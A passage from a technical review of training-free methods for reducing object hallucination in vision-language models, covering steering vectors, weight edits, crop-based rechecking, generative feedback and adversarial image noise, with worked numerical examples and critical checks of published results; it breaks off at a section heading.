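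| Model | Captions with an absent object: greedy / PAI / FADE | POPE F1: greedy / PAI / FADE |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49.8% / 35.6% / 46.6% | 85.9 / 86.0 / 86.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 57.8% / 57.4% / 55.0% | 85.5 / 85.9 / 85.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.4% / 48.6% / 49.2% | 83.8 / 71.0 / 83.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.2% / 29.6% / 31.0% | 90.9 / 91.0 / 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.6% / 37.2% / 36.6% | 87.7 / 88.3 / 87.8 |
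| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% / 55.4% / 55.8% | 89.9 / 90.0 / 90.0 |

On the three newer models, neither method changed either score by more than two points. FADE's large gain on InstructBLIP's captions is doubtful. Guo and colleagues report that 38.5% of the objects InstructBLIP named with greedy decoding were absent from the images. Fazli's and Wu's tests found baseline rates of about 17%, which suggests a fault in Guo's run. PAI's low F1 on InstructBLIP may reflect a poor adaptation, since Wu and colleagues list PAI as unavailable for that model.

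The gain on LLaVA-1.5's captions depends heavily on the choice of layer. Guo and colleagues removed the feed-forward contribution from each of layers 10 to 21 in turn. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object ranged from 46.6% to 60.0%, and only layers 10, 20 and 21 gave a lower rate than greedy decoding. The scores for layer 20 are identical to the headline result, so the researchers apparently chose the layer on the test images. The experiment also counts against their explanation, because removing layer 18's contribution raised the share to 54.0% even though that layer had the strongest harmful effect on the yes/no questions.

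There is also no simple rule for finding the right layer in another model. Guo and colleagues say that the best layer for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, layer 34 of 40, corresponds to layer 18 of 32 in the smaller version, even though layer 34 is 85% of the way through its network and layer 18 is only 56% of the way through.

### The case against visual neglect

Wu and colleagues found that making a model rely more on the image can worsen hallucination, whereas it should help every model if neglect of the image were the general cause. They tested this with two steering vectors, which are added to a model's hidden states. One shifted the model's preference between the image and the accompanying text, and the other shifted its preference between the image and its stored knowledge. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an absent object when the vectors are applied at equal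 strengths in each direction.

| Model | No change | More image, less text | Less image, more text | More image, less stored knowledge | Less image, more stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 67.8 | 53.0 | 48.2 |
| Shikra | 61.0 | 55.2 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 53.6 |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8 | 53.8 | 41.0 | 48.2 | 50.6 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6 | 49.4 | 38.4 | 58.6 | 40.0 |

Favouring the image over text helped LLaVA-1.5 greatly, which fits PAI's success on that model. On Qwen-VL, favouring the image made hallucination slightly worse, while favouring text reduced it by ten points. For three of the four models, relying more on stored knowledge worked better than relying less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that language priors are the main problem.

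The results are good evidence against a single remedy for all models but weaker evidence about the cause. Wu and colleagues do not report recall or caption length for these runs, so some settings may have lowered the hallucination rate by making the model mention fewer objects. InstructBLIP's captions also became more repetitive when the model favoured text. A vector that predicts whether a model follows the image in an artificial conflict may also change other things when added to an ordinary caption, such as how cautious the wording is.

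## Steering hidden states and editing weights without gradients

Wu and colleagues used regression to compute the steering vectors they added to hidden states, but most researchers use a simpler calculation. They run the model on pairs of inputs, such as a faithful and a hallucinated caption of the same photograph, and subtract one hidden state from the other. Some methods then add the resulting direction to the hidden states of every new input. Others remove it from the hidden states or the weights.

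### Making a steering vector

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a model produces these states for two photographs:

| | Faithful caption | Hallucinated caption | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Second photograph | (2, 5) | (3, 3) | (−1, 2) |

The mean difference is d = (−1.5, 2). Steering replaces a hidden state *h* with

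h + αd

where α sets the strength. Take the photograph of the table and lamp again, with the caption at "Beside the table stands a". Let the hidden state be (3, 1), and suppose that the lead of "chair" over "lamp" is the first number minus the second, which is 2. With α = 0.5 the state becomes (2.25, 2), and "chair" still leads by 0.25. With α = 1 it becomes (1.5, 3), and "lamp" leads by 1.5. But if another photograph does contain a chair and gives the state (5, 2), the same vector turns a correct lead of 3 into −0.5, and the model misses the chair.

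With α = 1, the vector lowers the lead of "chair" by 3.5 whatever the image shows. Steering just before the scoring step is therefore close to adding a constant to the logits, the control Bendre and colleagues used for contrastive decoding. A vector added in an earlier layer passes through more attention and feed-forward networks, so its effect can depend on the image.

Many methods replace the mean with the first principal component, the main direction in a set of differences, to filter out the quirks of single examples. Here that component is (−0.62, 0.79), nearly parallel to the mean. But standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, and would return the horizontal direction (1, 0), because the two differences vary only in their first number.

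### Latent space steering

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced visual and textual intervention (VTI) in *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*. VTI adds one set of vectors in the vision encoder and another in the language model. They had noticed that adding noise to an image changed about 15% of its visual features a lot. Averaging the features of many noisy copies reduced hallucination, whereas noise without averaging tended to increase it. Averaging is slow and loses detail, so they estimated its effect on the features once and applied the same change to every image.

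To make the visual vectors, they took 50 images, hid random patches of each in 50 different ways, and averaged the resulting features for each image. They subtracted the intact image's features from each average and kept the principal direction of the 50 differences. For the textual vectors, they compared 50 faithful captions with hallucinated versions. To create these versions, GPT-3.5 suggested objects that often accompany those in the caption, and LLaVA-1.5 wrote new descriptions that included some of the suggested objects.

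Liu and colleagues describe hiding "a few patches", but they set the mask ratio to 0.99. If this is the share of the image hidden, the average comes from almost blank images, and it is less clear why that average should represent stable features. They did find that features varied less under several kinds of distortion after they added the vectors.

The caption results, with up to 512 tokens allowed, were:

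| Model | Captions with an absent object | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0% → 35.8% | 75.2% → 76.8% | 102.2 → 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 54.0% → 43.4% | 71.1% → 70.1% | 115.3 → 105.8 |

VTI made the captions 8% shorter but barely changed recall, so the improvement did not come from leaving out real objects. For LLaVA-1.5, the visual vectors alone gave 43.2% and the textual vectors alone 41.0%. Liu and colleagues used strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 for captions to keep their length similar, since stronger steering presumably shortens them more. They used 0.9 for both vectors elsewhere.

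The yes/no results are harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8% to 86.5%, but two other studies reported about 85.5% on COCO questions with greedy decoding alone. Liu and colleagues say their baseline uses beam search, but that should not score so much lower than greedy decoding on questions with one-word answers.

### Choosing vectors for each question

VTI adds the same vectors to every input. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, argue that the right direction depends on the question. (This is not the team of Yin, Si and Wang, who tested contrastive decoding.) Their method, DMAS, works in three steps:

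1. It groups questions from AMBER and SEED, a multiple-choice benchmark, into four clusters by meaning. For each cluster it averages the difference in attention-head outputs between the right answer and a wrong one.
2. It makes a second vector from a clean image with a list of the objects in it, minus a noisy image with a list of absent objects. The two inputs differ in text as well as image, so this vector is not purely visual.
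3. For a new question, a small text model finds the closest cluster. DMAS then adds that cluster's vector and the second vector, each only to the attention heads where it is largest.

DMAS raised LLaVA-1.5's total on MME's hallucination questions from 565 to 660. Yin and colleagues present this 95-point gain as a main result, but a table in their appendix shows that greedy decoding alone scores 605, which leaves a gain of 55. With nucleus sampling, the gain was 17. Merging the four vectors into one, instead of choosing a vector for each question, gave smaller gains and made Qwen-VL worse than the original model on questions about position.

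The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 51.0% to 30.8%, five points below VTI. Yet 11.4% of the objects named were absent, slightly more than VTI's 11.1%. Captions that named fewer objects would produce this pattern, but Yin and colleagues report neither recall nor caption length. On newer models with greedy decoding, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 47.4% to 43.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 28.4% to 26.4% for InternVL3. With 500 images, changes this small could be due to chance.

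DMAS also improved LLaVA-1.5's general ability, raising its accuracy from 43% to 56% on ViQuAE, a test of factual knowledge about people and places in pictures, and from 53% to 62% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. In the same comparison, VTI lowered both scores by about a point. The size of DMAS's gains is hard to explain, because reducing hallucinations would not give a model new facts. The DMAS vectors come from questions with right and wrong answers, so they may partly encode how to answer test questions.

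Yin and colleagues used AMBER both to build their steering vectors and to test them, but this overlap explains little of the gain. When they built the vectors from POPE or another benchmark instead, LLaVA-1.5's F1 on AMBER was 86.0 or 86.9, compared with 87.2 for the original vectors and 71.2 without steering.

### Removing a direction

Instead of adding a vector, a method can remove whatever part of the hidden state points towards hallucination. In the example, the direction from faithful to hallucinated captions, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.6, −0.8). The new state is

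h − (h · v) v

where h · v multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. For h = (3, 1) this gives 1, so the new state is (2.4, 1.8) and the lead of "chair" falls from 2 to 0.6. A state such as (4, 3), for which h · v is 0, stays the same, whereas adding a steering vector would have moved it.

Editing the weights once can produce the same change. The lead of "chair" is w · h, with weights w = (1, −1). Removing *v* from *w* in the same way gives (0.16, 0.12), and multiplying this by the original state (3, 1) again gives 0.6. Each row of a layer's weight matrix is one such set of weights. Once the rows are edited, the model needs no extra calculation at each token. Nullu, a method from 2025, removes several directions in this way and uses the same edited model for every image.

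Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Editing*, argue that different hallucinations need different corrections. They had a language model write captions with wrong objects, attributes or relations. They then grouped the resulting differences in hidden states into clusters, seven for LLaVA-1.5, and took a few main directions from each. For a new image, the method runs the model again with 70% of the important regions masked and measures how the hidden states change. The more closely this change aligns with a cluster's directions, the more weight that cluster gets in the correction.

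The weights add up to one, so the correction is usually partial. If seven clusters had equal weights and their directions did not overlap, the method would remove only a seventh of the hidden state's component along each direction.

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, also edit the weights once and permanently, but try to make the edit more precise. Their method, MPD, is calibrated on pairs of faithful and hallucinated captions, between 500 and 5,000 in their tests. Because a hallucinated caption also contains correct statements, they first remove from its hidden states whatever the faithful captions can account for, and treat the remainder as hallucination. In layers 16 to 32, they then find the 6,000 rows of weights that most resemble this remainder and remove it from those rows only.

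Both teams report identical figures for greedy decoding, so their results are comparable. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image. The rates are lower than in most other studies because Zhu and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Nullu | Cheraghian and colleagues | MPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 15.2 | 14.6 | 12.8 |
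| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |

Adapting the correction to each image improved on Nullu by at most 0.6 points, no more than the variation between runs. Cheraghian and colleagues lowered the hallucination rate further by removing more directions, but the captions got worse. Going from 4 to 64 directions per cluster cut LLaVA-1.5's rate from 14.6% to 11.3%, but also cut its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written captions, from 15.6 to 12.7.

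MPD's gain is larger, but Zhu and colleagues used beam search with three beams, and Cheraghian's figures suggest that this accounts for one to three points of the improvement over greedy decoding. Beam search probably also explains why MPD took 3.7 seconds per caption instead of 3.1, since edited weights take no longer to run than the original ones.

MPD's results on other tests are less favourable than its captioning results. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions containing a hallucination fell only from 26.4% to 25.1%, with coverage about the same. On MMHal-Bench, the model's average score fell from 2.26 to 1.57, although the share of hallucinated answers hardly changed (60% to 58%), so the answers probably became less informative. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe 1.57 as the highest score. But GPT-4V, judging another set of answers, rated the edited model as more accurate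 and more detailed.

According to the abstract, MPD keeps 97.4% of general ability on LLaVA-Bench and MME. But LLaVA-1.5's scores on LLaVA-Bench rose after the edit, while its BLEU score fell to exactly 97.4% of its earlier value. The figure may therefore describe overlap with reference captions rather than general ability.

### An edit without example captions

Tiwari, Chordia and Prathosh (2026), in *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation*, edit the weights without any calibration pairs. An attention head calculates the raw score between two positions, with hidden states *xᵢ* and *xⱼ*, as

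xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

The matrix *M* is the product of the head's query weights, which process the current position, and its key weights, which process the positions it draws on. Singular value decomposition splits *M* into a sum of simple patterns, or modes, ordered by strength. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that the strongest modes represent general expectations about which things go together, and remove up to three of them in the middle third of the layers. They calculate the smallest change to the query weights that produces the new *M*. They leave the key weights unchanged because several heads share them.

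They compared the edit with greedy decoding and with removing the same number of randomly chosen modes. The first three columns of figures give the caption hallucination rates for these three methods. The last column gives scores for the unchanged model, the edit and the random control on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images.

| Model | Unchanged | Strongest modes removed | Random modes removed | MMMU |
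|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4% | 28.6% | 31.3% | 51.6 / 50.8 / 51.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.8% | 33.2% | 34.0% | 54.3 / 54.7 / 54.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 34.1% | 33.8% | 34.0% | 45.4 / 43.1 / 45.7 |

The average relative reduction of 4% comes mostly from Qwen2.5-VL. On that model, captions named slightly more objects after the edit (2.67 on average, up from 2.54), so the reduction did not come from naming fewer objects. The random control is a useful test that most steering papers lack, but it matches the edit only in the number of modes removed. Removing the strongest modes changes the matrix more than removing random ones, so a fairer control would change the matrix by the same amount as the edit.

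Tiwari and colleagues' hallucination rates are also hard to reconcile with their object counts. They label the rates as shares of captions, and report that 65% of the objects Qwen2.5-VL named were absent. Together, these figures would mean an average of more than five absent objects per affected caption, though captions named only about 2.5 objects on average. At least one of the two measures is probably mislabelled or calculated in an unusual way.

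Their own follow-up tests do not support the simple explanation that the edit removes hallucination. When they gave the original and edited models the same preceding text, the edit did not selectively make hallucinated nouns less likely. It increased attention to the image by about 0.4 percentage points in each later layer, and they suggest that this small effect adds up over a long caption. Editing the early layers lowered the hallucination rate to zero because the model no longer produced any recognisable objects.

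### Hallucination, brevity or a bias towards "no"

A vector computed from the difference between two captions reflects every way they differ. In the one pair that Liu and colleagues print, the faithful caption has about 130 words and the hallucinated one about 80, so the textual vectors may partly encode length. DMAS has a similar problem with yes/no questions, because the wrong answer is the opposite word. The correct answer to all of AMBER's questions about whether an object exists is "no", so a vector made from them could represent "no" rather than truth.

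POPE's adversarial split offers a check. The table shows how often models answered "yes" before and after each intervention, calculated from the published accuracy and recall:

| Method and model | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| VTI, LLaVA-1.5 | 77% → 80% | 25% → 15% |
| VTI, InstructBLIP | 83% → 86% | 38% → 31% |
| VTI, Qwen-VL | 71% → 78% | 7% → 11% |
| DMAS, LLaVA-1.5 (COCO) | 73% → 85% | 15% → 19% |
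| DMAS, LLaVA-1.5 (GQA) | 79% → 86% | 29% → 23% |
| MPD, mPLUG-Owl2 | 89% → 92% | 44% → 41% |

None of the methods works by answering "no" more often. In two rows the model hallucinated more, and its accuracy rose because it missed fewer real objects. In the other four, both kinds of error fell, which can result from less random sampling, whereas moving the threshold for "yes" cannot reduce both. The DMAS baseline matches the direct-sampling results of Leng and colleagues. Yin, Si and Wang found that LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding confirmed 9% of the absent objects in COCO's adversarial split, half as many as with DMAS. It was also slightly more accurate (83.6% against 83.1%).

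Yin and colleagues also reversed their vectors on Qwen-VL, and F1 fell, so the direction matters. But reversing a vector that simply pushes answers towards "yes" would also lower F1 on a model that answers "no" too often. Controls like those for contrastive decoding, such as a random vector of the same length or a constant added to the "yes" margin, would be more informative.

### Learning the direction by training

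*Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to find the direction. The method, AOD, labels hidden states by whether the model answered a question correctly and splits each state into a part along a direction *v* and a remainder. One small network learns to predict the label from the first part, and another learns to predict it from the remainder. Training adjusts *v* to help the first network and hinder the second, so that information about errors collects along *v*.

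AOD barely meets the definition of training-free. It keeps the VLM's weights frozen, but it needs labelled answers and trains two auxiliary networks as well as the direction. Cheng and colleagues mostly use the term for the decoding stage, though they also call the whole method training-free.

During decoding, AOD makes one version of the hidden state with the component along *v* reduced and another with it increased, then combines their logits as VCD does. If γ is the size of each change and β the strength of the contrast, and both versions go straight to a linear scoring step, the result is the same as scoring the single state

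h − γ(1 + 2β)(h · v) v

The contrast then only strengthens the removal of one direction, apart from the plausibility constraint that AOD also applies.

Cheng and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, and reported average gains of 6.4% on POPE and 6.0% on AMBER. They found that the direction learned from POPE did not reduce general ability, and that it improved results by 10.4% on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. However, for each hallucination benchmark, they learned the direction from a random 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%. If they divided POPE by question rather than by image, questions about the same photograph appear in both parts.

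A direction that predicts errors may largely predict the answer itself, because when a model says "yes" too often, most of its wrong answers are "yes". A suitable comparison would use the same 80% of the questions to choose a constant for the "yes" margin and apply it to the rest.

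## Looking at the image again

Steering hidden states and editing weights change how a model uses the visual tokens it already has, so neither helps when an object, such as a fork, is too small for the encoder to pick out. Other methods run the model again on a changed view of the image, such as an enlarged crop, an image generated from the model's own answer, or the original image with specially chosen noise added.

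Enlarging a crop spreads the region over more patches, so the encoder can represent it more finely, though the photograph itself gains no detail. In *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025) use crops to recheck Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers when they seem uncertain. They argue that simply asking a model to double-check its answer often fails because models tend to justify their first answer.

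### Measuring uncertainty

The method combines four signals into one uncertainty score:

| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | How evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, averaged over the answer | 0.30 |
| Attention dispersion | How evenly the attention behind a claim is spread over the image | 0.25 |
| Semantic consistency | 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between the answer and several sampled answers | 0.25 |
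| Hedging | The share of words such as "possibly" and "might" | 0.20 |

The first two signals use the entropy formula −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when all the weight is on one item and largest when the weight is spread evenly. If the total score exceeds 0.3, the method looks at the image again.

In one of Sanogo and Ardiccioni's examples, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.85 when asked whether there is a fork on a table that has none. If "no" gets the remaining 0.15, the token entropy is 0.42. They give an attention dispersion of 0.62. If the sampled answers have an average similarity of 0.8, the score is 0.30 × 0.42 + 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.33, just above the 0.3 threshold for a second look at the image. A more confident hallucination could score below 0.3 and not trigger a second look.

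Sanogo and Ardiccioni chose the weights on theoretical grounds and say the weights still need testing. The signals are also on different scales. Attention spread evenly over just four visual tokens has an entropy of 1.39, which adds 0.35 to the score, enough to pass the threshold without any other signal. The software presumably rescales this signal, but the published formula does not. Hedging barely affects the score, since one "possibly" in a 20-word answer adds only 0.01.

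### Crops and follow-up questions

The second look has five steps:

1. The method maps the attention behind the uncertain claim and marks regions that received less than 20% of the peak value as under-explored.
2. It crops these regions and enlarges them. The tests used two crops per round, enlarged 1.5 and 2 times.
3. It asks the model a narrow question about each crop, such as "Is there a fork visible in this region?"
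4. Fixed rules combine the replies with the first answer. A confident contradiction removes or changes the claim, new details are added, and an unclear reply leads to more cautious wording.
5. It recalculates the uncertainty and stops if the score is below 0.3 or has barely changed. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a maximum of three.

In the fork example, the method enlarges the part of the image showing the centre of the table, and the model detects no fork there. The probability of "yes" falls from 0.85 to 0.42 after one round and 0.12 after two.

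A crop can show that an object is present, but not that it is absent from the rest of the image. This is a problem because the method crops regions that received little attention. If the model had attended to a real fork and answered "yes", the crops would probably come from elsewhere on the table. The model would correctly find no fork in them, and the rules could then change the correct "yes" to "no". The method may therefore push answers towards "no" even when the crops contain no useful information.

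Sanogo and Ardiccioni acknowledge that attention sometimes points to the wrong regions. They also note that enlarging a region doesn't help when the model misinterprets what is plainly visible, for example by describing a walking person as running.

### Results and ablations

On POPE's adversarial split, the method raised accuracy from 75.9% with greedy decoding to 78.7% after the first round, 79.8% after the second, and finally 80.6%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 38.5% to 28.7%. Some of that drop may come from cautious wording, since MMHal-Bench can reward evasive answers. In one example, "The car is black" became a statement that the car was dark, possibly black or dark blue.

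Sanogo and Ardiccioni also removed parts of the method and measured adversarial accuracy again:

| Version | Accuracy | Gain over greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.6% | 4.7 points |
| No semantic consistency signal | 79.4% | 3.5 points |
| Whole image at its original resolution instead of crops | 78.1% | 2.2 points |
| Random refinement without uncertainty guidance | 77.2% | 1.3 points |

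They conclude that unguided correction is ineffective, but it produced more than a quarter of the gain. Asking again about the whole image produced almost half of it. The crops and the guidance appear to add something, if the figures are reliable.

### Inconsistent figures

Sanogo and Ardiccioni do not separately report how often the model said "yes" to present and absent objects, but these rates can be calculated from their published scores. The adversarial accuracy and the yes-ratio, which fell from 68.2% to 56.4%, imply that hallucinations fell from 42% to 26% of the questions about absent objects, and that recall fell from 94% to 87%. They also imply that F1 rose from 79.6 to 81.8, a gain of 2.2 points, but the paper gives 77.5 and 82.4, a gain of 4.9.

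Calculating the rates from accuracy and F1 gives a different result:

| Split and scores used | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random, accuracy and F1 | 83% → 82% | 10% → 4% |
| Popular, accuracy and F1 | 83% → 85% | 17% → 13% |
| Adversarial, accuracy and F1 | 83% → 91% | 31% → 30% |
| Adversarial, accuracy and yes-ratio | 94% → 87% | 42% → 26% |

The questions about objects that are present are nearly the same in all three splits, so recall should hardly vary between them. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) reports recall for LLaVA-1.5 of 79% on two splits and 78% on the adversarial one. Qwen2.5-VL's baseline recall is 83% in the first three rows, so the wrong figure is probably the baseline yes-ratio of 68.2%. But recall with the method is 82%, 85% and then 91% on nearly the same questions, which is also hard to explain.

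The last two rows lead to different conclusions about what the method achieved. If the yes-ratios are right, true and false positives both fell, and adding a constant to the "yes" margin might have worked as well. If the margins formed two bell curves of equal width, one for present objects and one for absent objects, shifting the threshold until the baseline hallucinated on 26% of absent objects would give an accuracy of 80.4%, against 80.6% for the method. If the F1 scores are right, a constant can't explain the result, but the method hardly reduced hallucinations. Sanogo and Ardiccioni did not test a constant shift.

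The MMHal-Bench result has a similar problem. A hallucination rate of 28.7% is impossible with 96 answers, since 27 hallucinated answers would be 28.1% and 28 would be 29.2%. An average of several runs could give 28.7%, but the paper mentions no repeated runs. In any case, the improvement is only nine or ten answers.

The paper is also inconsistent about how much computation the method requires. It gives a fivefold increase in one place and an eightfold increase in another. The eightfold figure counts one initial answer, three sampled answers and two crops in each of two rounds, although the experiments allowed three rounds. The measured time per question rose from 3 to 8 seconds, which is less than threefold. Short replies or parallel processing could explain why time increased less than computation, but the paper equates the two increases.

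The materials promised in the reproducibility statement include "proposed evaluation protocols" and "expected performance characteristics", but not the model's answers to individual questions, which would resolve most of these discrepancies.

### A weak baseline

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored much higher in other tests. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports an adversarial accuracy of 86.0% with greedy decoding, ten points above Sanogo and Ardiccioni's baseline and five above their improved result. Its accuracies and yes-ratios are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 questions per split and a margin of error of roughly five points. Guo and colleagues, also using greedy decoding, found an average F1 of 87.7 over the three splits, compared with Sanogo and Ardiccioni's 82.0 without their method and 85.5 with it.

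The yes-ratio differs even more, since the model in *To See or To Please* answered "yes" to 38% of the adversarial questions, not 68%. If the model normally says "no" too often, a method that pushes answers towards "no" would be more likely to lower its accuracy than raise it. Sanogo and Ardiccioni tested no other model, so their results do not show whether the method helps when the baseline is strong.

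The way a program reads a model's answers can distort a baseline. LLaVA-1.5 has separate tokens for "yes" and "no" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space. Jayakumar and Thilak found that the model always answered POPE with the capitalised tokens that include a space. When they compared the logits of the lower-case tokens without a space, the adversarial yes-ratio rose from 45% to 76% and F1 fell from 82.2 to 76.1, although the model's answers had not changed. There is no evidence that Sanogo and Ardiccioni made this mistake, but they do not explain how they read the answers.

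Jayakumar and Thilak also tried nine corrections of their own on LLaVA-1.5, six of them meant to ground answers in the image, and none improved on the baseline. The model attended more to the image when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This counts against the assumption that errors come from too little attention to the image, though it doesn't show whether the model attended to the right region.

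### Drawing the answer

If a caption describes a photograph correctly, a picture generated from the caption should resemble the photograph. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*. LLaVA-1.5 captioned 1,000 images, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, made pictures from the captions. Captions with more hallucinated objects tended to produce pictures that looked less like the originals (a correlation of −0.63 between hallucination and resemblance).

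Their method, DeGF, uses the drawing to change the model's answer. It first has the model write a description, then generates a picture from it. The model answers again, this time with two runs at each token, one on the photograph and one on the drawing. DeGF measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ on a scale from 0 to 1. If z(y) is a token's logit with the photograph and z′(y) its logit with the drawing, the new score is

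z(y) + 3 z′(y) if the difference is below 0.1

2 z(y) − z′(y) otherwise

The second formula is VCD's with α = 1. The first treats agreement as confirmation and strengthens whatever both runs favour.

Agreement can also reinforce a mistake, because a drawing made from a hallucinated caption will often contain the hallucinated object. Suppose that "chair" leads "lamp" by 1 with the photograph of the table and lamp, and by 2 with a drawing that includes a chair. With only these two candidates, the difference between the runs is 0.03, so DeGF adds the scores and the lead of "chair" grows to 7. If the drawing showed the chair more clearly and "chair" led by 5 with it, the difference would be 0.13. DeGF would then subtract the drawing's scores and correct the hallucination, with "lamp" winning by 3.

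Zhang and colleagues compared DeGF with direct sampling. On POPE's adversarial COCO questions, DeGF raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 77.4% to 81.6%. The published precision and F1 imply that the model answered "yes" for 20% of absent objects instead of 31%, and for 83% of present ones instead of 86%. However, Yin, Si and Wang measured 83.6% accuracy and a 9% hallucination rate with greedy decoding alone. On the random split, DeGF's 89.0% accuracy was higher than their greedy result of 87.1%.

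The drawing seems to account for only part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues also tried always adding the drawing's scores and always subtracting them:

| Version | POPE accuracy, random split | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 83.1% | 26.2% |
| Always subtract | 87.9% | 21.0% |
| Always add | 88.4% | 21.6% |
| Choose by difference (DeGF) | 89.0% | 18.4% |

Each fixed rule alone gave most of the improvement, though the two use the drawing in opposite ways. A likely reason is that sampling became less random, since every version also applies a plausibility constraint, and adding scores that agree widens the gaps between tokens. Testing the constraint alone would help separate these effects. For captions of the same maximum length, Zhu and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 20.4% with greedy decoding, only two percentage points above DeGF.

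The best evidence for DeGF comes from MME's hallucination questions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 644 with DeGF and 562 with direct sampling. Yin, Chen and colleagues measured 605 for greedy decoding. The counting score rose from 122 to 150 with DeGF, but only to 126 with VCD.

On longer captions, DeGF took 13.9 seconds instead of 3.4, including 3.8 seconds to generate the picture. *Toward More Reliable Multimodal Systems* (Wan, 2025) pairs DeGF with ONLY, a faster method that needs one query and changes one layer.

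### Adding noise to the image

*Poison as Cure* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) presents visual adversarial perturbation (VAP), a method that searches for image noise that improves a model's answers. Random noise, by contrast, usually makes a photograph harder to read. Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an image that people usually design to make a model fail.

VAP scores each candidate image on three goals. The answer to the question should agree with a description the model writes without seeing the question. Both the answer and this description should also differ from the model's description of a heavily distorted image, because that description is likely to reflect language priors. CLIP's text encoder measures how similar the texts are. None of the goals uses the correct answer, so a hallucinated object that appears in both the answer and the first description raises the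 score on the first goal.

The search estimates a gradient without access to the model's weights. It adds ten random patterns *γ* to the image *x*, one at a time, and calculates

gradient ≈ 1/(10β) × Σ [L(x + βγ) − L(x)] γ

Here *L* is the combined score and *β* is the strength of each trial pattern. VAP adds together the patterns that raise the score, subtracts those that lower it, and changes the image by a small step in the resulting direction. Because VAP needs only the model's answers, it could in principle work on a closed commercial model.

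VAP raised F1 on POPE's adversarial split for all eight models tested, by between 0.42 and 2.09 points. The table shows four of them, with hallucination rates calculated from the published precision and recall:

| Model | F1 | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.8 → 82.8 | 90.7% → 92.0% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| InternVL2 | 80.7 → 82.8 | 71.6% → 73.7% | 5.8% → 4.3% |
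| Qwen2-VL | 86.0 → 87.0 | 84.9% → 85.3% | 12.4% → 10.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 86.3 → 86.7 | 80.7% → 81.1% | 6.3% → 5.6% |

Recall rose and hallucinations fell on all eight models, which a constant shift cannot achieve. Zhang and colleagues also tested random noise of equal strength, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than VAP's, so disturbing the image does not by itself explain the gain. Noise optimised for a different photograph would be a stricter control and would show whether the pattern has to suit the image.

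However, tuning may explain some of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights of the three goals and the amount of distortion separately for each model, and do not say that they used images other than the test images to do so. When they varied the weights on InternVL2, F1 ranged from 84.8 to 86.5, a spread nearly as large as VAP's biggest gain. That comparison includes three results for the default weights, 86.2, 86.4 and 86.5, so repeated runs can differ by about 0.3 points, which is close to the smallest reported gain.

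It is unclear how much time VAP adds. It needs 22 model outputs to score the original image and ten trial patterns, and one more for the distorted image. Yet Zhang and colleagues report only 298 extra milliseconds on InternVL2-8B, which normally takes 160. Either the runs happened in parallel or the figure covers only part of the search. Using a one-billion-parameter version of InternVL2 to find the noise cut the extra time to 39 milliseconds and kept about three quarters of the accuracy gain.

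The evidence from captions is weak. Zhang and colleagues asked for a short caption of each of 1,000 images and limited responses to 30 characters, enough for little more than the main object. VAP reduced the number of captions that mentioned an absent object by one to nine, depending on the model.

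## Checking a finished answer with other models

*RelCheck* (2026) argues that a model that rechecks its own answer, even on an enlarged crop of the image, may repeat the original mistake because both attempts rely on the same flawed vision. Instead, other models, such as an object detector, can compare the finished answer with the image.

### Woodpecker

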